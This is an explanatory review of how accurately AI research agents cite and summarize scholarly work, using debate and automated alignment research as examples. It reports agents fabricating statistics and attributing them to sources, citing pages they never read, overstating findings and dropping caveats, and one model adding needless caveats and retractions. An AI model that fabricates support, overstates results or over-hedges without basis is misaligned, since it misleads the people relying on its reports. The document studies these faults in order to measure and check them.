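Another common fault is to credit a paper with a claim it only repeats from another source. For example, Chen and colleagues briefly mention an argument by Bowkis and colleagues about the dangers of automated research. If a tool cites Chen and colleagues for that argument, it credits the wrong people, and a reader who checks the citation won't find the reasoning behind the argument.

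The most misleading case is a source that describes a view in order to reject it. Suppose someone writes in a forum debate: "Many of us hope that a judge who hears both sides will usually pick the honest one. I believed this for years. But a dishonest debater can make claims faster than any judge can check them." A tool then reports that the writer expects judges to pick the honest debater. The post does contain that view, but the writer now rejects it. Alignment posts often set out an opponent's argument at length before answering it, so a tool that retrieves short passages may give the model the argument without the answer.

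A claim can be true even if the page cited for it does not support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared chatbots' claims with the pages they had found. Many claims were supported by a different page cited elsewhere in the same answer, and others by a page that the chatbot had retrieved but never cited. One reason may be that a model does not necessarily cite the text it draws on. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss looked inside a retrieval-augmented model and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

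### Precision and recall

Researchers measure these failures in two main ways. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a source that have one that supports them. Suppose a tool writes a five-sentence review in which every sentence needs a source:

| Sentence | Citations | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Yes |
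| 2 | Two | One does, the other is only on the same topic |
| 3 | One | No |
| 4 | None | – |
| 5 | None | – |

Two of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 50%. Two of the five sentences have adequate support, so recall is 40%. Citation support is the share of cited statements that the source supports. It excludes sentences 4 and 5, so it is two out of three, or 67%.

A tool can improve some of these scores without becoming more reliable. If it deleted the bad citation from sentence 3 but kept the sentence, precision would rise to 67% and citation support to 100%, while recall would stay at 40%. A high precision score therefore means little if the tool leaves most of its claims uncited.

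### How benchmarks judge support

A long report can contain over a hundred citations, so most benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, set research agents 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields. Software pulled out each statement with its link, merged duplicates and downloaded the page. A Gemini model then decided whether the page contained enough evidence for the statement. For each report,

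citation accuracy = supported statement–link pairs / all statement–link pairs

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. This is a form of precision, so uncited claims do not affect it, although a report with no citations at all scores zero.

To check the judge, Du and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's on 100 pairs. It agreed with 96% of the human verdicts of "support" and 92% of the verdicts of "not support". That is accurate enough for estimating the share of citations that are sound, but less reliable for judging individual citations. Suppose 900 of 1,000 citations are sound. The judge would wrongly flag 36 of these and correctly flag 92 of the other 100. It would estimate that 87.2% are sound, close to the true 90%, but 28% of its flags would be wrong.

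Agreement is lower when the judge also has to say what went wrong. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had people sort 50 sentences into six categories, such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations". Their automated method chose the same category as the people 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa between two people working independently was only 0.71, so part of the difficulty is in the task.

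The choice of judge can greatly affect the scores. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, had three models grade the same reports. Changing the judge moved some systems' overall scores by 27 points out of 100, but the top four systems stayed in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have favoured its own family, since it scored the two stand-alone Claude models 10 to 12 points higher than Gemini did, and no other system more than 5 points higher.

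Nobody appears to have measured how often citations support the claims that language models make about alignment writing. The COLM questions come closest, since much experimental alignment research also studies language models. An automated judge might do worse on forum debates than on the web pages in these tests. In the example above, the post contains almost the same sentence that the tool attributes to its writer, so a judge that checks for matching text could easily mark the citation as supported.

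### What the tests found

Du and colleagues tested four early research agents in the spring of 2025. The last column is an estimate derived from their averages:

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90% | 31 | About 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 84% | 8 | About 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81% | 111 | About 25 |
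| OpenAI Deep Research | 78% | 41 | About 12 |

Gemini and Grok have similar citation accuracy, but a Gemini report contains far more bad citations because it has far more citations overall.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found much lower figures in a later test, reported in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had 14 models write cited reports and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts only 39% to 77% of the time. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but only 48% supported the claim. A reader who clicks a few links and skims the pages would therefore trust the reports far too much.

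This doesn't show that agents got worse between 2025 and 2026, because Onweller and colleagues used a stricter test. A citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it, and any uncertainty counted as failure. If a model puts one link after four sentences and the link is meant only for the last, the test can count three failures. The true figure for these models is probably higher than the test suggests, but people would have to check the citations to establish by how much.

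Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could use its tools. With 2 calls, the sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With 150 calls, the figures were 17% and 58%. The links stayed just as relevant, so the models seem to have kept finding suitable pages while losing track of which page said what. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the 2-call figures may rest on very few citations. (The exact figure for GPT-5.4, 78.6%, is what 11 out of 14 would give.)

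*DRACO* reports similar-looking scores of 42% to 65% for "citation quality", but its graders worked from a list of points for each task, and the points on citations mostly concerned whether the report cited the right primary documents. A report that cited all of them could score well even if it misdescribed several.

### Where the errors arise

A deep research agent is often several agents that pass text to one another. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source systems of this kind: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They compared each agent's sentences with the text that agent had received, which let them separate its own mistakes from those it inherited. They sorted the mistakes into four types:

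- **Hallucination.** Nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance.** The sentence depends on a note that had no citation.
- **Uncited output.** The agent received a fact with a citation and dropped the citation. AI-Q's orchestrator did this with a point from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter.
- **Insufficient citations.** The sentence's citations cover only part of it. One sentence cited a PwC press release for a billion-dollar investment in AI, and added that this was 0.5% of annual fee income. That percentage came from other documents.

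The share of sampled sentences with a mistake varied greatly from step to step:

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting passages from one page | 4% | 6% | – |
| Summarizing one page | – | 1% | 15% |
| Summarizing several pages together | 62% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 71% | 47% | 50% |
| Drafting chapters | – | 62% | – |
| Assembling the report | 31% | 17% | 93% |

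The agents were fairly reliable with one page at a time. Most problems arose when they combined several pages, which a literature review requires. This is partly due to weak models, since the systems used small, cheap ones for many of the earlier steps.

In the finished reports, citation recall was 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues traced AI-Q's failures back and attributed 85% to the orchestrator, even though the researcher agent made mistakes far more often. The 85% doesn't mean that the earlier steps were sound, because the method works backward from the end and stops at the first agent found at fault. If the researcher invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the failure would count only against the orchestrator.

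About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors in the final reports were citation mistakes, in which the agent had some basis for the sentence but the reader couldn't trace it. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal codes of its own notes, which are useless to anyone outside the system. More seriously, TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly made up precise statistics and attributed them to sources that did not contain them. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well for overall quality as MS-Agent's, another sign that the impression a report makes is a poor guide to its accuracy.

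Two simple changes to AI-Q each raised recall from about 65% to 70% on a larger set of questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. The recall gain is modest, with a standard error of about 4 points on each figure, but precision also rose, from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction.

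Some errors begin earlier, when an agent cites a page it has not read. Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely on previews in search results without opening the pages. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, a study of conclusions stronger than their sources warrant, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found that OpenAI's Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A preview may contain the cited fact, but it seldom includes the caveats.

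### What 90% support means for one review

Suppose a tool writes a review with 60 citations and each has a 90% chance of supporting its sentence. The expected number of failures is 60 × 0.1 = 6. If the errors are independent, the chance that the review has none is

0.9^60 ≈ 0.0018

or about 0.2%. This is why results per answer look so much worse than results per citation. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. Across the seven models in that study, the sources failed to support 50% to 90% of responses in full.

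The failures are probably not independent, however, because one misreading can affect several sentences. Hirsch and colleagues traced a case in which a searcher made up a claim and the researcher and orchestrator both passed it on. Suppose the 60 citations refer to 20 papers, three times each, and the tool either understands a paper or gets it wrong all three times. The expected number of failures is still six, but the chance of a review with no failures is now 0.9^20, or about 12%. Errors can also cluster by subject. If the tool handles experiments well and conceptual arguments badly, the student's review of a philosophical question could have many more than six failures, even if the tool's average failure rate is 10%.

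### How accurate are people?

Human authors also cite sources that do not support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 audits that compared statements in medical papers with the works they cited. About 17% of the statements were inaccurate, and roughly half of these errors were serious. At that rate, a review with 60 citations would have about ten errors, five of them serious. Baethge and Jergas's 2015 review put the overall rate at about 25%, so the estimate depends a good deal on which audits are included.

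The support rates for tools and medical papers probably don't measure the same thing, so a tool with 90% support may still be worse than the average medical paper, even though its rate is no lower. The human auditors of the medical papers counted small discrepancies that a judge model might let through. Medicine may also differ from alignment, where nobody seems to have audited human citations either.

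Comparisons are better when the same people grade both the human's writing and the tool's. Skarlinski and colleagues did this in their 2024 study of PaperQA2, comparing Wikipedia articles about human genes with articles on the same genes written by a system built on PaperQA2. The sources supported 86% of the system's cited statements and 71% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia is easier to beat than a specialist's review, and the researchers were testing their own system, but the graders applied the same standard to both sets of articles. Researchers could run a similar test for alignment by grading the human-written entries in the Shallow Review alongside a tool's account of the same agendas.

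## Do summaries overstate findings and drop caveats?

A summary can cite the right paper for the right result and still mislead by leaving out the conditions under which the result holds. In a 2025 test, most language models did this often, and more often than experts who summarized the same papers. Tests of 2026 models suggest that overstatement is still common in research reports, although the newest GPT models have become so cautious at some tasks that they add unnecessary caveats.

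### Three ways to broaden a finding

Overgeneralization means stating a finding more broadly in a summary than the original text does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for three forms of it:

- A summary may drop a quantifier. "Three of the five models we tested deceived the user" becomes "Language models deceive users". Linguists call the second kind of sentence a generic, because it describes a whole category without saying how many members it covers.
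- It may turn the past tense into the present. One abstract reported that coffee did not cause significantly more premature heartbeats in a trial, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee does not do so.
- It may turn a description into advice. Claude changed a finding that supported the use of the Mediterranean diet into a statement that the diet should be considered for certain patients.

A single sentence can both overstate a finding and drop its caveats. In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This summary omits the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and it adds a claim of safety that was not in the trial's stated conclusion.

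### What the 2025 test found

Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models write 4,900 summaries: 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from journals such as Nature and Science. Two specialists marked whether each text contained a broad conclusion of any of the three kinds. A third person, who did not know where the texts came from, marked 100 of them and largely agreed with the specialists.

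Some originals contain broad conclusions too, so the researchers subtracted these:

overgeneralization = (summaries with a broad conclusion − originals with one) / number of texts

The newer models summarized only the 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 already had a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o received a plain request for a summary, 65 of its summaries had one, so its rate was (65 − 20) / 100 = 45%. The table gives the number of broad summaries for three different requests:

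| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. They rarely made conclusions too narrow. Given a plain request for a summary, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three.

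None of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, but they may still have tended to overgeneralize. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many broad conclusions as the originals contained, and only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which Peters and Chin-Yee count among the models that overgeneralize. The number rose with each Claude version they tested, from 19 for Claude 2 to 31 and then 40. They suspect that training partly explains the rise in newer models generally, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

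For the full articles, the researchers compared three models with experts who write summaries for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so this is not the same as 4.85 times as many broad summaries. If half of the experts' summaries were broad, their odds would be 1, and the models' odds of 4.85 would mean that

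4.85 / (1 + 4.85) ≈ 83%

of the models' summaries were broad. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles themselves. But these experts write for other experts, and university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse. The comparison also left out Claude.

### Why did asking for accuracy backfire?

The third request in the table included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. Overall, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the plain request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, however, became narrower.

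Nobody knows why this happened. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare it to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one. Another possible reason is that the request does not mention scope. A model can follow it and still broaden a claim, because "The drug lowers blood sugar" is not obviously inaccurate as an account of a trial in which it did. That would explain why the request failed to help, but not why it made things worse.

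Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, worked better. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, which many people assume is ChatGPT's usual setting.

A small example shows why chance might matter. Suppose a model reporting a result gives "reduced" a probability of 80% and "reduces" 20%. At a temperature of 0.7, the chance of "reduces" is about 12%. That is low, but a summary counts as broad if even one of its conclusions is. If the summary reports four results and each carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one slip is

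1 − 0.88^4 ≈ 40%

A temperature of 0 would prevent random slips in word choice. But if the model gave "reduces" the highest probability, it would produce that word every time, so a low temperature can't correct a consistent bias. Many chatbots also don't let users change the temperature.

### Is a broader summary always wrong?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, an essay about the study, Grawitch objects that abstracts are an unusually cautious standard for judging summaries. People read summaries to make sense of research, which takes some interpretation, and researchers generalize freely in their discussion sections. The study can show that a summary is broader than its source, but not whether the broader claim is reasonable.

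Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be justified and can make science easier to follow. They used the original text as the standard because a person who asks only for a summary wants to know what that text contains. They did not assess whether the evidence supported each broad statement.

The better standard depends on the question. If the philosophy student asks what a paper found, a broader answer credits its authors with a claim they may have deliberately avoided. If she asks what the paper implies for her own topic, the model has to generalize, and its answer should make clear which claims are the paper's findings and which are the model's inferences.

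### Abstracts can overstate papers

Abstracts can be less restrained than Grawitch suggests. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an OpenAI model to rate how confidently different sections of about 14,000 articles stated the main result. In six of the eight journals, the discussion was less confident about the main result than both the abstract and the conclusions, though discussions may speculate more widely. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections were about equally confident. The evidence comes from one model and one publisher, and Thelwall did not compare the ratings with people's because the aim was to learn how a model would interpret the text.

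A tool that reads only abstracts could therefore summarize them perfectly and still overstate the research. It would also miss some results. *Drift Inspector* (2026), which itself relies on abstracts to study trends in language-processing papers, warns that abstracts omit technical nuance and negative results. Paywalls often limit a tool to abstracts. Most alignment papers are free on arXiv, so this is less of a problem for them, but the designer still has to make the tool read them in full.

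Machine learning abstracts have also become less cautious. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) compared 44,946 papers published at four leading conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT. Hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. With abstracts averaging 177 words, that is a fall from about one hedging word in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" stayed about as common.

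Jang and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with language models removing cautious wording from the text they help to write. If research norms had changed instead, they argue, assertive words should have become more common too. This argument is weak, because authors who are short of space can cut "may" without adding "prove". The study also compared time periods rather than papers written with and without AI. Whatever the cause, a summary that keeps every hedge in a recent abstract will probably contain fewer hedges than a similar summary of a 2021 abstract.

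### How people and models interpret generics

Broad wording does more harm if readers take it at face value. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, had 432 people rate conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Some conclusions were generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", while others were in the past tense or included a hedge. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the same material. The table shows how ratings of the generics differed from those of laypeople:

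| Group | How widely the claim applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Specialists interpreted generics more narrowly than laypeople did, and the models interpreted them more broadly than either group. A small group of other experts, including humanities scholars, did not differ from laypeople. So when an alignment researcher writes "debate improves oversight" with one experiment in mind, a philosophy student may well read it as a general truth. A model that summarizes the paper may not correct that reading.

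Peters and colleagues also asked people and language models how a researcher should report a statistically significant effect of medium size. Of the people, 64% preferred "This study suggests that..." and only 6% preferred a bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often saying it was clearer for non-experts, while DeepSeek mostly chose "This study suggests". These answers are consistent with the many generics in the 2025 summaries, though they don't show how a model will summarize a real paper.

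### Have newer models improved?

Newer models have replaced all ten in the 2025 study, and nobody appears to have repeated it on the current ones. Grawitch used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize the study itself and did not reliably see the same broadening, but he tested only that one article.

Singha Roy and colleagues provide much better evidence on a related fault they call smoothing, in which a report draws a firmer or broader conclusion than its sources justify as a group. For example, one report concluded that building images from discrete tokens was more promising than an approach based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two cited papers supported this, but one of them also included a test in which a version of Stable Diffusion scored higher, and a third paper got good results by combining the approaches. A person who checked only whether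 a cited paper supported the conclusion would have found nothing wrong.

To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues extracted the main conclusions from each report. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. Software grouped the evidence by topic, and a judge model then scored the conclusion from 1, for no smoothing, to 5, for a fundamentally misleading claim. These are the results on the largest of their four sets of questions:

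| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The GPT models did better than the Claude models here, whereas Claude had stayed closest to the originals in 2025. This doesn't show that GPT is now better at summarizing one paper, because reconciling many sources is a different task. The percentages also depend on the method, since an agent told to find objections can probably find some qualification to almost any conclusion. The large differences between systems are therefore more informative than the exact rates.

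Gemini cited far more documents than the GPT models and wrote the longest reports. But within each system, reports that cited more documents had hardly any more smoothing, so the number of documents cited does not seem to be the cause. Singha Roy and colleagues think that agents would smooth less if they read more of what they cite. That is plausible, although Luna was one of the two most careful systems and did not open most of the pages it cited.

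### Too many caveats

Some new models instead add unsupported qualifications when they revise a text. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. They counted the qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph. In paragraphs that analysed results, the authors' own versions had 0.04 of these per 100 words, and GPT-6 Astra's had 1.30.

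Astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%. Two doctoral students checked a sample of Astra's changes against the full papers and found that most of its retractions were justified. In one unjustified retraction, Astra wrote that the evidence did not establish that summaries in the journal eLife simplified research more, although the paper's readability scores confirmed it. The added qualifications were less useful. Of the 60 that the students checked from three models, they agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong.

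As in the 2025 study, the wording of the request made a large difference. The models added no unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish a paragraph. When asked to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, with no mention of reviewers, Astra added about 80% as many as it did for peer review. Asking for accuracy therefore made the newer models' revisions more hedged, whereas it had made the older models' summaries bolder. Both results may be right, since Liao and colleagues did not test summaries, but "be accurate" looks like a poor way to ask a model to preserve the original's scope. Astra added fewer qualifications when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, though still far more than when asked only to polish.

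### How an alignment result loses its limits

None of these studies specifically tested summaries of alignment papers. The experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents competed with researchers to correct failings of language models, shows what such a summary could lose. Each version below leaves out a little more than the last:

| Version | What has changed |
|---|---|
| 1. On seven failings of small language models, the best of roughly 150 attempts by AI agents scored higher on fixed tests than the best idea from 28 researchers, who could not revise their ideas after a trial. | Nothing |
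| 2. On seven failings of small language models, AI agents scored higher on fixed tests than 28 researchers who could not revise their ideas. | The score is no longer the best of many |
| 3. On seven failings of small language models, AI agents scored higher on fixed tests than 28 researchers. | The unequal conditions have gone |
| 4. AI agents beat experienced researchers at correcting failings of language models. | The seven failings, the small models and the tests have gone |
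| 5. AI agents are better than people at alignment research. | One experiment has become a general truth |
| 6. AI companies should leave alignment research to AI agents. | A description has become advice |

The first omitted detail can affect the size of the result. Suppose all 150 attempts were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, with a standard deviation of one point. We would still expect the highest score to exceed the average by about 2.6 points. A reader of the second version can't know that some of the agents' lead may come from this kind of luck.

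By the fourth version, the summary has lost nearly every limit, but it still describes a past event in the past tense, so the method in the 2025 study would not count it as an overgeneralization. It would count only the fifth and sixth versions. The method can therefore miss serious omissions, and it also counts some harmless changes of tense.

A summary can also lose these limits without using any new words. Deleting "small" from "small language models", for example, makes a claim much broader, even though every remaining word comes from the source. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, had five openly available models write very short summaries of 35,621 biomedical abstracts. Between 33% and 40% of the words in the models' summaries were not in the abstract, compared with 46% in summaries by researchers. The models therefore stayed closer to the original wording, but this doesn't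 show that they kept the limits.

Chen and colleagues put their most important limit in the title, which refers to "well-characterized" failures. A tool that started from the fifth version, which lacks this limit, might report that the experiment contradicts Bowkis and colleagues' warning about tasks that people find hard to supervise.

### When the caveat is an assumption

In much conceptual alignment research, the caveats a summary could drop are the assumptions that the conclusions depend on, rather than the limits of a sample, dose or test. Suppose a forum post argues that honest debaters will win if a judge can check any single step of an argument and every false argument contains a faulty step that the opponent can find. A tool that summarizes the post as "Honest AI systems win debates" has dropped both conditions.

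When a summary drops a limit from an experiment, the broader claim still has some evidence behind it. Here, the author may not believe the remaining claim at all. They may doubt that the second condition is realistic and have written the post to work out what debate would require. The author can be certain that the reasoning is valid and still doubt the conclusion. If they think each condition has a 60% chance of being true, and the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

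The measures described above would probably miss this error. Philosophers and mathematicians normally write in the present tense and in general terms, so the original post may already be classed as broad, in which case the summary can't be classed as an overgeneralization. Counting hedging words would not help much either, since the list Jang and colleagues used does not include "if" or "assume".

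Assumptions are also easy to overlook. An author may state one at the start of a post, or in an earlier post in the same series, and never repeat it. Others are part of a definition. For example, a proof about "rational agents" may define them as having unlimited computing power. A summary that keeps the term but omits the definition will seem to describe systems that someone could build.

Researchers could test for this by having experts list the assumptions behind each post's conclusion and counting how many a summary keeps. Until someone runs that test, the philosophy student would probably do better to ask which assumptions an argument needs, and which ones the author defends, than to ask for an accurate summary.

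## How can a tool's answer be checked?

A reader can check a cited answer by asking, in order, whether each cited work exists, whether its details are right, whether it supports the claim, whether the answer keeps to its scope, and whether anything important is missing. Software can catch many invented references in seconds, but only a reader who knows something about the field can judge an omission.

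### Looking up a reference

Software usually traces a reference in three steps:

1. **Match the title.** It searches databases such as Crossref, where publishers register their articles, for the closest title.
2. **Resolve the identifier.** If the reference has a DOI or an arXiv number, the software finds the work with that number and compares its title, first author and year with the reference.
3. **Copy the record.** Once it has identified the work, it takes the authors, year and venue from the database, so the model doesn't have to write them.

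An identifier normally leads to a single record, but titles can match more or less closely. One common measure is

similarity = words in both titles / different words in the two titles together

Suppose a tool cites "Debate helps judges supervise language models", and the closest title in the database is "Debate helps judges supervise chess engines". The titles share four of their eight distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. A checker that accepts anything above 0.3 would wrongly confirm the reference. One that requires 0.85 would reject it, but also reject real papers whose titles changed between preprint and publication.

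Tay lists about ten free or paid checkers of this kind, some of which run on the user's own computer. In Tay's test of 100 references from the search tools Consensus and Undermind, a checker confidently matched 93 and flagged seven as suspicious. All seven were real works with defective records, such as a missing DOI or an altered title, so a flagged reference needs a search by hand. The reader still has to open matched works too, because some indexes list papers that do not exist.

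### A test of copied records

Some faulty references may be innocent mistakes. In the statement quoted in *machine learning research is not serious research*, NeurIPS gave the example of authors who partly describe a paper to a model and ask for its BibTeX, a common reference format with separate fields for details such as authors, title and year.

In April 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested a similar request in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They chose 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, including highly cited, rarely cited and very recent ones. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, each paper's title and first author and asked for the BibTeX. Software compared up to nine fields per entry with database records, and another model judged the 6% of fields that simple matching could not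 settle.

The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Accuracy fell from 92.7% for highly cited papers to 65.0% for recent ones, although the models searched in nearly every case. Many of the errors do little harm, since the models left out 10.1% of the fields and made up only 1.8%. The results for authors are too high, however, because a list of authors counted as right if the first surname matched, and the request had already supplied that surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

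Of the 1,372 faulty entries, 895 had only one or two wrong fields, and just 14 took three or more fields from a different paper. When that happens, the authors, venue and year tend to be wrong together, so a reader can usually detect the mix-up by checking those three fields.

The remedy that Rao and Callison-Burch tested is clibib, a small program that takes an identifier, web address or title and fetches the matching record without using a model. In the one-step version, the model could call clibib while it searched. In the two-step version, the model wrote its entry first, software then fetched the record, and the model revised the entry to match. The table shows the share of fields that were right:

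| Model | Web search only | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | – | 94.9% |

The two-step version raised the share of entries with every field correct from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% for the one-step version.

Rao and Callison-Burch think the two-step version works better because the model doesn't have to search and revise at the same time. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison is not quite fair because the software took each paper's address or DOI from the study's own records in the two-step version, while the model had to find it in the one-step version. Someone who starts with only a title should expect a smaller gain. The correct answers also came partly from clibib, which may have raised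 both versions' scores. For a single reference, it is simpler to export the citation from the paper's page.

### When the source is a forum post

Even for published papers, lookup fails more often in AI than in some other fields. In the one-step test, 18.2% of clibib's lookups for AI papers found nothing, compared with 2.8% for quantum computing. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this gap to workshop papers and preprints that lack DOIs or are not yet in the databases. Forum posts normally have no DOI and never enter these databases.

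The post's own page has to take the place of the database record. A reference to a post should therefore include three things:

- **A stable link.** A LessWrong address contains a code that identifies the post even if its title changes. The Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's database and automatically copies new posts there, as *welcome and faq* explains, so one post can have two addresses. A checker should compare the codes to avoid counting it twice.
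- **An archived copy.** Authors can edit posts at any time. A dated copy in the Wayback Machine preserves the version that the tool or the researcher read.
- **A quoted passage.** A sentence copied exactly from the post lets software search for it in the page or in a full copy of the forum. If the search fails, either the author has edited the post or the model has changed the words.

Given a web address, clibib can also read a page's title and author directly. This might work for forum posts, but Rao and Callison-Burch tested only papers.

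### Checking support and scope

Quoted passages also help with the third check, whether the source supports the claim. A user can ask the tool for the exact sentence behind each claim and confirm with an ordinary text search that the sentence is in the source. The user then needs to read the surrounding paragraphs, because the sentence may describe a view that the source rejects. A claim that combines two papers needs a passage from each.

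Some software also tries to assess whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. Tay describes SemanticCite, which reads the full text and labels each citation as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. These labels can help a reader decide which citations to check first. But when most citations are sound, even an accurate tool will raise many false alarms.

A reader can check the scope of an answer by writing down what the researchers tested, what they compared it with and under what conditions, then looking for each item in the answer. Software can list the numbers and words such as "some" or "if" that the answer has dropped, but deciding which of them matter takes judgement. For a conceptual post, the reader can instead list the assumptions behind the conclusion.

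### Looking for what is missing

No check can prove that an answer is complete, but a reader can look for omissions by rewording searches for objections, reading the comments under a post and looking through later works that cite a paper. For technical alignment research, the Shallow Review provides a separate list to compare with the tool's references.

Two searches can also give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population:

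estimated total = (works found by A × works found by B) / works found by both

If one search finds 20 relevant works, another finds 15, and 10 are in both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the searches found 25, so about five are probably missing. This assumes that the searches miss works independently. Two tools that use the same index have the same gaps, which makes the estimate too low.

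### Do readers notice faults?

A reader might hope to skip these checks when a text seems trustworthy. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers can at least recognise a model's writing. Its 69 participants had a background in machine learning or a related subject, and most had a doctorate or were working towards one. They evaluated three kinds of abstract: human-written originals, versions that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote from the paper, and originals that Llama edited.

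About half of the readers had to guess which kind of abstract they were reading. They got 35 of 98 guesses right, or 36%, where random guessing would give 33%. They mistook 20 of the 33 model-written abstracts for purely human work. Some of their clues were misleading. One reader attributed a model's abstract to "a well educated researcher" because it was so clear, and another suspected that a model had written a human's abstract because it gave no results.

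Some readers knew who or what had written each abstract, and others had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, the readers who knew gave average trust scores of 0.83 to edited abstracts, 0.78 to human-written ones and 0.54 to model-written ones. The order was reversed among the readers who had to guess, though none of their scores differed clearly from neutral. Trust therefore seems to depend partly on how an abstract is labeled.

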